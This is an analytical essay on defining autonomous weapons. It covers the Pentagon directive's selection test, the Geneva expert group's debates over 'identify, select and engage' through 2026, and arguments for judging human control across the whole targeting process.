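Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon can stay semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" rather than each individual target. The directive's examples, which Just Security quotes, are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. The repeated "particular" suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the directive does not clearly specify how tightly bound a group must be.

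The sensor fuzed weapon, which scatters small munitions over a cluster of tanks, shows why the category exists. Scharre considers it semi-autonomous because the pilot knows which vehicles are under attack. If a pilot dropped the same weapon blindly into an area, he writes, it would be selecting its own targets. Whether a group of targets counts as specific therefore depends partly on what the person knows at the moment of release, which an inspector could not learn by taking the weapon apart.

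Some target groups stay in place after an operator selects them. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the radio link, using computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Parked aircraft can't scatter in the last seconds of a drone's flight, so the group the operator selected was probably still there when the drone arrived.

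In Just Security's harder case, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks. According to Just Security, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside the area the brigade had assigned them.

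The risk of hitting a tank outside the formation rises quickly after the sighting. Suppose, for illustration, that the formation has ten tanks that can cross country at 30 kilometres an hour, and that the region has an average of one other tank per 20 square kilometres. Two minutes after the sighting, the ten must be within a kilometre of where they were. That circle covers about 3 square kilometres and will rarely contain another tank, so a drone that attacks a tank there will nearly always hit one of the ten. After 20 minutes, the circle has a radius of ten kilometres, covers 314 square kilometres and contains about 16 other tanks. A drone that attacks the first tank it finds will then hit a member of the formation only about two times in five. The other tanks may also be lawful targets, but nobody has considered them.

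The brigade could try to keep the category by redefining the group. If the group is "these ten tanks", the drones have to recognise each one again. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that weapons might eventually do this from a vehicle's unique signature. If the group is "any tank within these 314 square kilometres", the drones have the same kind of instruction as a Harpy, with tanks in place of radars.

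The 2012 directive's treatment of missiles that lock on after launch offers a better clue. It counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets they chose. By analogy, a group would be specific only while the weapon is unlikely to encounter anything else that fits its target profile, the stored description it matches against its sensor data. The tanks would count as a specific group at two minutes but not at 20. But the directive gives no minimum probability, so a commander who launches after eight minutes would still not know which kind of weapon the swarm was.

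A separate rule, described by the Congressional Research Service, helps determine what the swarm should do, but not how to classify it. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. A swarm built to this rule would need a time limit as well as a geographic boundary.

### What US policy requires

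Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that its drafters left the phrase out intentionally. Many people, including senior American officials, believe the directive does require one, which he calls a myth. He also rejects the beliefs that it bans some or all autonomous weapons and that it limits research, prototypes and experiments.

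The directive does require "appropriate" human judgment, which Horowitz explains to mean that someone who can be held accountable makes an informed decision before force is used. When a ship's crew switches a Phalanx to automatic, for example, a commander has authorised the gun to protect the ship and an operator has judged that the moment calls for automatic mode. He applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers in a war zone. The commander who sends it supplies the judgment, though nobody picks the individual bombers.

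That aircraft is autonomous by the selection test, but it could still be lawful to field under the directive. The test therefore helps determine how closely officials must examine an American weapon, but not whether the armed forces may use it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human in the loop for decisions about their use.

All weapons the directive covers must undergo testing. Some autonomous ones also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, three top officials have to agree each time, including the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. Non-lethal systems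 and those that defend bases and ships are exempt from the extra review, and the directive does not cover mines.

The word "appropriate" is broad. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level of judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". This fits a step allocation better than a single label, but it doesn't give designers a specific level to aim for.

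Just Security reads the directive more restrictively, to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may describe what officials have approved so far, which the public can't fully know. But Horowitz's reading is a more convincing account of the rules, and the Congressional Research Service also says that US policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons.

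Kahn (2023) observed in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the 2023 revision clarified the policy without changing it substantially. The next revision could change it more. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the president's June 2026 order as an instruction to rewrite the directive. It is still unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. Once it does, the law gives it 30 days to notify the defence committees in Congress and explain the changes.

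One phrase in the White House order could affect the selection test. The new directive must be consistent with a policy that military AI be "controllable", which the order defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this would require a human on the loop and rule out a Harpy that nobody can call back. Under a looser reading, engineers could meet the requirement by correcting the software between missions, so it would change very little.

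### What counts as selecting

Critics object that "select" has no agreed meaning. A homing missile's seeker picks one signal out of several, so some writers conclude that homing missiles select their own targets. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then have existed for nearly 75 years and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". To prevent this reading, their definition of an autonomous weapon adds the condition that no person has chosen the particular targets it attacks.

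The added condition shifts attention from the seeker's electronics to the person's decision. The 2012 directive does something similar by defining target selection as the determination that an individual target or specific group of targets is to be engaged. Both wordings work well for the homing missile, and neither requires settling whether a machine really "decides" anything.

Classifying by selection and engagement still leaves room for disagreement about what the person has to choose. Watts describes homing munitions as semi-autonomous weapons that attack "prespecified target categories". Scharre considers the Harpy autonomous because it attacks a category, whereas homing munitions attack specific targets. On Watts's wording, a Harpy might count as semi-autonomous, since people specify the types of radar before launch. He presumably does not intend this, because he also defines an autonomous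 weapon as one that can identify, track and strike prespecified target profiles. With a Harpy, a person selects the type and the machine selects the individual radar, so a definition has to state which of these choices it means. Scharre and Horowitz do so with the word "specific", but that word leads to the trouble over groups.

### Approval in name only

An operator who presses "approve" for every vehicle the software proposes has formally selected each one. The weapon then counts as semi-autonomous and may avoid the extra review, though the operator has added nothing to the software's choice.

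The directive also defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do, so some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission alone. Its American manufacturer, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

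Scharre and Horowitz avoid the overlap by using "intended" in both of their definitions. But a change in orders or software settings could then make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without any visible difference. AeroVironment says that operators must approve strikes by its Switchblade 300, a small loitering munition, and can call them off. Its officials have also said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with the Switchblade "pretty much exists today". Watts, who has catalogued such weapons from public sources, concludes that outsiders generally can't tell whether a system is autonomous, because they can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

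Defenders of the test can answer that it was never meant to measure the quality of a decision. The directive has a separate requirement for that, appropriate human judgment, which applies to semi-autonomous weapons too. It also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, so that their decisions are informed.

They could also read "selected by an operator" strictly. Scharre focuses on selection because a person who knows the specific target can judge whether to attack it, and an operator with no basis for refusing has not made that judgment. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took a similar view of supervision in 2013, writing that humans are "de facto out of the loop" if machines act too fast for a supervisor to override them. Counting empty approval as out of the loop too would close the loophole, but somebody would have to show that the approval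 was empty. An inspector could, for example, mix known false targets into an exercise and count how many the operators refused, though foreign governments and the public would rarely see the results.

### Defensive weapons inside the category

The remaining objection applies Scharre and Horowitz's own reasoning to their definition. They warn against definitions that cover wide swathes of existing weapons, but theirs covers Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, and 25 navies operate Phalanx. Their appendix lists 16 defensive systems as selected examples, three of them not yet in service at the time. They found only two lethal weapons in service that select and engage targets without human supervision: the Harpy and the PMK-2 mine. In 2015, then, the category consisted largely of weapons that Scharre and Horowitz did not consider the problem.

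They reply that these weapons are exceptions with narrow uses. The weapons protect crewed vehicles and bases, they fire at objects and not at people, and a person on the spot can disable them by hand if the software stops responding. Some also have no workable alternative, because a system that shoots down a rocket just before it hits a tank can't wait for anyone's approval. The Pentagon similarly includes such weapons in its definition but exempts them from the extra review.

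This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that who selects the target does not determine whether a weapon is acceptable. Scharre and Horowitz accept this and list other factors that affect the risk, such as whether the weapon moves, how many civilians are nearby and how much damage it can do.

Long use is also weaker evidence than it seems. Watts argues that decades of operating air defences have shaped what states regard as an appropriate level of human control. If he is right, exempting these systems because they are familiar means judging new weapons by a standard that came from habit. The conditions that make a system tolerable can also change while the way it selects targets stays the same. If a force moved a Phalanx from a warship to the end of a civilian runway, for example, many more harmless aircraft would fly towards it.

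## How the Geneva talks have defined identifying, selecting and engaging

The governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have had the same difficulties with "select", groups of targets and empty approval. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. In 2023 states told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without settling what kind of instrument that would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). From 2024 the group's Dutch chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, after each round of comments. He called it his "best guess" in a speech to other delegations (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

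### The wording from 2014 to 2026

Sari has traced the main changes through the group's records.

| Date | Text | Functions named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | ICRC | "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets" |
| April 2015 | ICRC | Select and attack, with "select" covering search, detection, identification and tracking |
| 2019 | GGE conclusion | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" |
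| August 2024 | Rolling text | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" |
| November 2024 | Rolling text | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" |
| May 2025 | Rolling text | "select and engage a target" |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | "identify, select, and engage a target" |
| June 2026 | Rolling text | The same, with an exemption for specific targets |
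| September 2026 | GGE final report | "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |

The ICRC's 2014 list of critical functions separated acquiring and tracking a target from selecting it. A year later, the ICRC defined selecting a target to include searching for it, identifying it and tracking it. Under this definition, selecting covers everything a Harpy does between reaching its search area and diving at a radar. The definition also makes it harder to claim that a person has "selected" a target by approving the last step. Switzerland adopted it word for word in 2016. The ICRC itself was less consistent. Four days after setting out the definition in 2015, it listed identifying, selecting and attacking as three functions in its closing statement to the same meeting.

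In 2018, Britain told the Geneva group that a system such as the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its crew has set, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view, the Phalanx is not an autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon's definition covers it.

In 2019 the GGE agreed its first conclusion on the subject, which joined the three functions with "or". Read literally, it would cover a homing missile, which has autonomy in engagement because it steers itself into its target. In 2025 the states that wanted "and" cited this conclusion as precedent, but Sari points out that they had misread it. Some governments had already used both words. A group led by the United States wrote "or" in a 2022 paper, and an overlapping group submitted draft treaty articles in 2023 with "and" in the preamble and "or" in article 2.

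The rolling text of August 2024 used "and" to join identifying, selecting and engaging, but its clause about supporting these tasks could have covered software that produces target lists, such as the Gospel. The November version dropped that clause and introduced "and/or". Under the new wording, a system qualified if it engaged a target by itself and also identified or selected it by itself. A weapon that finds a truck, waits for an operator's click and then attacks would meet this definition. Supporters of "and/or" wanted a broad scope with no loopholes. Opponents feared that the definition would cover weapons that armed forces already use lawfully.

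In May 2025 the chair tried to end the argument by deleting "identify", arguing that identification normally comes before selection and that "select" covers it. Many delegations welcomed this in September 2025 because it kept the scope from becoming too narrow. Others replied that identifying and selecting are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them blurred the line between autonomous weapons and weapons the group was not discussing. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a stored target profile.

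The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, restored the verb and left out the definition. It also added a subparagraph on targets whose features people set in advance. The June 2026 version extended that subparagraph.

The group officially adopted its final report at the end of its session on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th after the chair proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". Still, more than 70 states now regarded the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 Brazil had spoken for a year earlier.

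### Five meanings of "identify"

One reason the verb kept coming and going is that delegations meant different things by it. Sari finds at least five senses in the group's records. Applied to the hunt for a mobile missile launcher, they are:

1. Detecting. A sensor registers that some object stands out from the trees around it.
2. Recognising the intended target. The truck in view is the very launcher that planners approved.
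3. Matching a profile. The truck fits a stored description of launchers of that type. This is now the dominant sense.
4. Preparing the profile. Before anyone activates the weapon, people decide which features count as those of a launcher.
5. Classifying in law. Somebody concludes that the truck is a military objective and therefore open to attack.

A three-verb definition covers different weapons depending on the sense of "identify." A Harpy detects signals and matches them with its library, so it identifies radars in the first and third senses. No weapon would qualify under the fourth sense if the machine had to do everything alone, because people prepare such libraries before the weapon is switched on. The fifth sense would be nearly as restrictive, since existing weapons compare signals with profiles and don't reason about the law. Yet some of the delegations that welcomed the verb's return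 in March 2026 had this sense in mind. They argued that it strengthened the link with the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians.

A 2025 background paper by the chair reduced the confusion by sorting identification into three types: work done before activation, anything done after activation from finding new targets to recognising a known one, and recognition of the intended target alone. But the paper did not set a single meaning, and neither did the December or June texts.

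Separating "identify" from "select" also narrows the second verb. If identifying covers everything involved in learning what an object is, selecting can mean only the decision to act on that knowledge. The law of war sometimes uses "select" in this sense. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, concerns the choice among targets already established to be military. A Harpy that finds only one matching radar still selects it in this sense, because it commits to attacking that radar instead of flying on. In practice, its software may do the matching and the committing in a single operation, which makes the two steps hard to separate in a machine.

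"Engage" has been less disputed. Everyone in the group takes it to mean carrying out an attack with force, but there was a late dispute over whether the force had to be lethal. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the debate on 1 September, shows Israel and Greece supporting the words "with lethal force". Belgium objected that they might exclude cyber weapons and other weapons with no inherent capacity to kill. The final text refers instead to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

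Before adoption, the chair tried to rule out the apparent implication here that a Harpy that wrecked an unattended radar would not count. In a second United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, so a weapon that could kill is covered even when it is used in a way that kills nobody.

### "And" or "or"

A definition that lists several functions also has to specify whether the machine must perform all of them. A person or a machine can perform each of the three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging), which gives eight possible divisions of the work. Seven of the eight count as autonomous if one automated function is enough, as in the 2019 conclusion, but only one does if the machine must perform all three. The November 2024 formula covers three, because it requires the machine to engage the target and also to identify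 it, select it or do both.

If selecting includes identifying, a drafter who uses the May 2025 formula, "select and engage", still has to choose whether the machine must both identify and select, or do at least one of the two, to count as selecting. If it must do both, the formula again covers only one of the eight ways to divide identifying, selecting and engaging between a person and a machine. If either is enough, it covers three.

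Three examples show why the definitions matter: a homing missile fired at a ship the crew has chosen, the Harpy, and the hypothetical weapon described earlier. In the hypothetical case, software finds a vehicle and proposes it as a target, a person approves the attack, and the missile then homes in by itself.

| | Homing missile | Harpy | Proposed target, approved by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identifies | Depends on the sense | Yes | Yes |
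| Machine selects | No | Yes | No |
| Machine engages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Identification, selection or engagement" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Identify and/or select, and engage" | Depends on the sense | Covered | Covered |
| "Identify, select, and engage" | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

All the definitions cover the Harpy, as long as "identify" means matching a profile. Many governments dislike "or" because it would also cover homing missiles, which they own in large numbers and consider lawful. Under the November 2024 formula, the status of a homing missile would depend on whether recognising a target that somebody else has chosen counts as identifying it.

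Supporters of the broader wording worry most about the last column. Under "and", a state could put a weapon outside the definition by taking just one function away from the machine, for example by giving a Harpy a radio link and an operator who approves every radar. This rubber-stamping objection came up again at the March 2026 session, and it is sound. But "or" is a poor remedy because it would also cover a satellite-guided bomb that a pilot drops on a bridge, at least if steering to set coordinates counts as engaging.

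The table assumes that the software and the missile form one system. If the Maven Smart System proposes a target and a gun crew fires an ordinary shell at it, identification is the only automated function, and the software applies no force. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, noted that the description in an earlier rolling text would not cover decision-support systems.

The final wording makes this boundary less certain. The June text covered weapons and "functionally integrated" components, whereas the September text covers a combination "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts this. Engineers design a missile and its launcher to depend on each other, but the sensors, analytical software and guns in a loose network can also operate together, with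 different parts finding and confirming the target on different days. Because the definition depends on what the combination can do, software that *may* feed such a network could become part of a weapon system. States might then have to review its legality as they do for weapons. It is unclear whether the group intended this.

### Subparagraph A and the specific target

The subparagraph that the chair added in December 2025 became paragraph 25(a) of the final report, and it now does more than the verbs to determine which weapons count. It was originally meant to close a loophole. When a machine must perform every listed function to meet the definition, each extra verb gives governments another way to argue that a weapon falls outside it. A government could argue, for example, that the Harpy doesn't identify radars without human help, since people compiled its library. Under the December text,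 a system isn't excluded just because a human operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)".

In March 2026 several delegations complained that this clause was too broad. People also set the parameters of a homing missile's target, so the clause could cover the fire-and-forget missiles that the word "and" had excluded. On 5 March the chair added a second sentence to exempt a system when the people behind the attack choose the specific target. By June the exemption applied when they determine "the specific target or group of targets".

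The first sentence therefore keeps weapons aimed at categories of target inside the definition, and the second exempts weapons aimed at specific targets. This distinction is very close to the Pentagon's line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it classifies the homing missile and the Harpy as the Pentagon does.

When software proposes a target and a person approves it, the result depends on what "determines" means. A commander who studies the evidence and decides to attack has presumably determined the target. An analyst who accepts a name after 20 seconds has less clearly done so. Sari treats systems as exempt if the machine identifies and engages but people make all the choices. His reading is natural when the choice is real, but the June text sets no minimum for the effort or knowledge behind that choice.

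The main sentence of the definition concerns what a system can do, and the chair said that the system's purpose and primary function do not matter. The exemption depends on what people did before a particular attack. A drone that can hunt alone or follow an operator's choice, such as the Harpy NG, would therefore be covered in the first case and exempt in the second. This is workable for rules on use but awkward for rules on making or stockpiling weapons, which the December text also contained, because nobody has chosen a target for a drone in storage. Under those rules, coverage would presumably have to depend on capability, and the exemption would be of little help to the drone's owner.

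Delegations spent much of the last session on the phrase "group of targets". In the debate on 1 September, Norway said it understood one vehicle with a known licence plate to be a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" to be a specific group, because its members are together in space and time. On this reading, three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a group, so a weapon sent after all three would stay inside the definition. Strangely, the exemption covers the convoy but not the three fighters, although a person who picks out three individuals has made a more exact choice than one who points at a convoy.

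The chair gave a looser explanation before adoption. He described a "specific group of targets" as a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system works out what to attack. He did not require the members to be close together, so the three fighters might still count. The case of the brigade whose swarm arrives 20 minutes after a sighting is unclear under either account, because the personnel determined a particular formation but the drones have to work out which tanks to attack.

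Brazil wanted to add a condition that people determine the circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. According to a United Nations transcript of the previous day's debate, one delegation thought this might address the concern that exempting fire-and-forget weapons made the definition too narrow. The chair proposed the words "and the moment of engagement", Britain preferred "circumstances", and the United States suggested the timing of the attack.

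Israel opposed the added condition. It argued that what mattered was who determines the target, and that a person has already made that judgement by the time the weapon is launched. China pointed out that armies have used weapons that the victim sets off since the First World War. Nobody can know in advance when those will engage, so the condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Belgium feared instead that autonomous weapons would fall outside the definition, though an extra condition on an exemption can only make the exemption harder to obtain. Singapore observed that nobody can "determine" the weather or an enemy's next move. It proposed that people should take account of the anticipated circumstances, and South Korea agreed.

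The dispute was more about the time between choosing a target and striking it than about vocabulary. If a planner chooses a particular truck and the drone reaches it six hours later, the truck may by then be parked outside a clinic. Under the June exemption, the target still counts as already chosen. Brazil's condition would have required the planner to have also considered where and when the strike would happen. When the chair explained "specific group of targets", he mentioned only who had determined the group.

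### One verb or three

Sari would return to "select and engage", with "select" covering identification. His main reason is that neither identifying nor selecting is ever fully automated, because people define the target sets and profiles long before a weapon is switched on. Asking whether the machine performs all of either function therefore doesn't distinguish one weapon from another.

He also doubts that a person and a machine can take one function each. If people identify the targets, down to the individual truck, and software then approves the attack by applying a rule those people wrote, the people have in effect chosen the truck. Some tasks fit neither verb. Developing a target involves both gathering information and making choices, while checking the quality of intelligence involves neither. A broad verb covers all these tasks. It also weakens the rubber-stamp argument, because a final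 click is a small part of a selection that the machine has otherwise carried out.

One argument for separate verbs is that military staff treat establishing what an object is and deciding to attack it as different jobs, often for different people. Sri Lanka told the group in 2026 that they are two distinct steps. Separate verbs also allow separate rules. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 called for a new legal review when a modification significantly affects a weapon's identification, selection or engagement functions. With "identify" on the list, the maker of new recognition software can't easily avoid this review by claiming that the weapon still selects targets as before. Some states also prefer three verbs joined by "and" because they want a definition that excludes existing weapons.

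Sari is probably right that the definition cannot rest on the verbs. He would instead look closely at which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. But a treaty has to draw a line somewhere in that division of labour, and the broad verb does not supply one. Subparagraph A draws the line according to who determined the specific target. With it, the two-verb and three-verb definitions give the same result for the homing missile and for the Harpy. They might still differ on the approved proposal, because the broad verb directs attention to how much of the selecting the person did.

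Campaigners have cared more about the definition's scope than its grammar. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, called one of the rolling texts sufficient for the group's purposes and advised states to leave further debate about the definition to treaty negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in the week of 16 November, was to decide whether such negotiations would begin. Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put the proposal's main terms in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. The draft included "consider and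 formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

The proposals kept getting weaker through Friday night. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the proposal on screen was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

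日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the resulting text should be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Since the group works by consensus, either country can block a recommendation for binding rules.

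The conference also left the content of the instrument open, including whether it will prohibit anything. The September definition could still change, because paragraph 25(c) makes it "without prejudice" to future understandings, as Türkiye stressed when it agreed to join the consensus. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that references to human judgement and control do not require a person to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. According to EJIL: Talk!, the unresolved questions in paragraph 25 are likely to return in any future negotiations, where any state that dislikes the exemption for specific groups could try to rewrite it.

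## The case for judging human control over the whole targeting process

Every definition of autonomy that states have tried in Geneva is based on what a weapon does after someone activates it. Another view is that no function inside the weapon is decisive, because people exercise most of their control earlier, through planning. Someone who takes this view of a Harpy asks who decided to attack radars, where, with which weapon and on what evidence, and cares less about what picked the individual radar.

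Ekelhof makes the most detailed case for judging human control over the whole targeting process. She talked with more than fifty practitioners from several countries, including target analysts, planners, weapons specialists, operators, commanders and legal advisers, so her account is good evidence of how Western staffs organise targeting. It is weaker evidence of how well they do it, because the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, the defence ministry cleared it for release, and her interviewees are anonymous.

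### How staff develop a target

Ekelhof divides target development, the second phase of NATO's six-phase cycle, into five functions: analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation.

Her example of target analysis, the study of an enemy system's weak points, is an oil refinery. A bomb on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins a plant the attackers may later have to pay for. Disabling the refinery without explosives would take refinery experts and specialists in non-lethal methods, and NATO has few such specialists. Choosing the refinery as a target also means choosing which part of it to affect, and how.

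Preparing targets ideally starts in peacetime, but governments find it politically awkward to do this in a country they are not fighting. According to Ekelhof, NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. After that, forces mostly react to targets as they appear.

Vetting checks whether the intelligence is right and whether the target still does what the analysts think it does. A target's function can change quickly. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command post but leave a week later, and local people may then start to return.

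During validation, staff check the target against the commander's aims and the rules. They also ask whether it is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if nobody attacked it, and they coordinate with other operations so that the strike doesn't hit friendly forces.

The air, land, maritime and special operations forces then nominate targets for a joint target list. Being on this master list does not authorise an attack on a target. Staff use the list to draw up a restricted list, a no-strike list and, in the last function, the prioritised list that the commander approves. Each entry on the prioritised list includes a proposed means of attack and any restrictions on it.

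Ekelhof calls target development "arguably the actual critical function of target selection". It happens before anyone uses a weapon, and much of it has no direct connection to weapons. She concludes that the debate should be about autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons.

Her account shows that people make many selections before launch, but it does not show that the last selection is unimportant. If the target is a depot on the prioritised list, people have already made that selection before the bomb is released. With a Harpy, planners may carefully choose the type of radar to attack, but the weapon still selects which individual radar to destroy.

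### A pilot who never sees the target

Ekelhof's best argument against focusing on the person who releases the weapon is based on an ordinary bombing mission. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that gives her own views, she describes an F-16 pilot who has to attack a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain.

Finding the compound is mainly navigation, because the pilot already has its coordinates. Fixing it would normally include looking at it, but the cloud prevents that, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on earlier checks by other people. A building needs almost no tracking. At the target step, the pilot loads the coordinates and, if the risk to civilians is low, may be allowed to strike without asking again. A computer then suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. Afterwards, the pilot may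 be able to report only that the bomb hit.

This pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful. The mission still has a human in the loop by Scharre and Horowitz's test, because people chose the compound. Ekelhof contrasts the mission with the standard of Article 36, a British campaign group, which holds that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding why, is not human control in any real sense.

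She asks whether the armed force as an organisation controls the critical decisions, which several people make at different times. She calls this "distributed control", and thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the pilot has control.

The example shows that a rule requiring a human at the moment of release could add very little. But it is a favourable one for Ekelhof, because the target was fixed, the risk to civilians was low and there was plenty of time to plan. A crew on a dynamic mission may be given only an area to patrol and, later, the minimum information needed to attack, sometimes without learning what kind of target it is. Ekelhof says control is distributed in these missions too, and that the pilot's part in keeping the attack lawful may be very different.

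### Roorda's point of no return

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, also argues that a weapon cannot be judged apart from the planning around it. Unlike Ekelhof, he singles out one decision as central, the one after which people can no longer influence the violent effects.

For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that people can reprogramme in flight, it comes after launch, once reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, even though the platform fires its own munitions later.

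Whoever lets an attack pass this point has to judge whether its likely effects will comply with orders and the law. Roorda lists five things that affect this judgement:

- the situation at the time of the decision;
- how the weapon will work and what effects it will have;
- what could change before those effects occur;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the orders and the law require.

A person who is not convinced should postpone or cancel the attack, or return to planning. Planners can reduce the uncertainty by naming more specific targets, shrinking the area, shortening the operation, collecting more intelligence or choosing another weapon. A crude weapon may therefore be acceptable in a simple setting. Roorda also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because its responses are harder to foresee.

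Since people make all these choices, Roorda concludes that weapon systems are "never truly autonomous". In his view, anyone who says humans are out of the loop must be defining the loop very narrowly.

His own description of NATO's procedure raises a difficulty for this conclusion. He distinguishes targets that staff have fully developed, such as a particular vehicle at a known location, from targets that belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a vehicle of the second kind turns up, staff must collect more data about it, and someone with the authority to do so must approve the attack before it goes ahead. A platform that hunts tanks on its own would attack without this step.

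Roorda could answer that the launch decision replaces the approval of an individual strike. But someone approving a strike on a newly found tank has information about that tank, while someone launching the platform has to predict what it will find. The Pentagon's distinction between a specific target and a category of target therefore also applies within the planning process.

### The Dutch wider loop

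In October 2015, the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and its advisory committee on public international law, known as the CAVV, published a joint report, also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It set out terms for this way of thinking by separating a narrow loop from a wider one. The narrow loop contains only the weapon's selection and engagement of targets. The wider loop also includes setting objectives, choosing targets and weapons, planning the attack and deciding to deploy the weapon.

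A Harpy's operators are therefore outside the narrow loop but inside the wider one. A weapon would be "beyond the wider loop" only if machines ran the whole process, from setting the military objective to deciding when and where to attack.

The Dutch advisers argued that a weapon like the Harpy applies rules set by people rather than making its own decisions. People fix the type of target, the area and the time in advance, and the weapon checks what its sensors pick up against those rules. The commander therefore makes the decision to use force earlier, when choosing to deploy and activate the weapon. That commander needs to know more than one who can follow each attack closely, including how often the sensors misread a signal and whether the programmed target description could also fit something harmless.

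On this account, human control is a matter of degree. It is greater when a weapon has few tasks, stays in a predictable environment, operates briefly and cannot move far. It could disappear if a weapon learned to rewrite its own rules, because nobody could then predict its behaviour.

In a second report, the AIV and the CAVV (2021) extended the wider loop to the people who design and buy weapons. They argued that no one person should ever carry the whole responsibility, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process control should come. A chart they commissioned from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, divides a weapon's life into three stages. In the first, developers write and test the software. In the second, the buying state tests and certifies the weapon and reviews its legality. In the third, commanders and operators decide how to use it.

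The Geneva group has used a similar framework. In 2018 it said that human responsibility should cover a weapon's "entire life cycle" and listed points of human involvement, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Australia has described its own version to the group as a "system of control", in which safeguards build up from design to use.

In 2015 the advisers said that the wider loop gave people enough opportunity for control, but by 2021 they wanted some of that control to continue after launch. Their 2021 report recommended that weapons shut down if they malfunction or operate for longer, or over a larger area, than planned. It also recommended that operators be able to monitor them remotely and intervene, especially when the force could be lethal. The advisers concluded that no state could lawfully use a weapon that applies machine learning to select and engage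 targets if people have no part in the attack and no chance to intervene.

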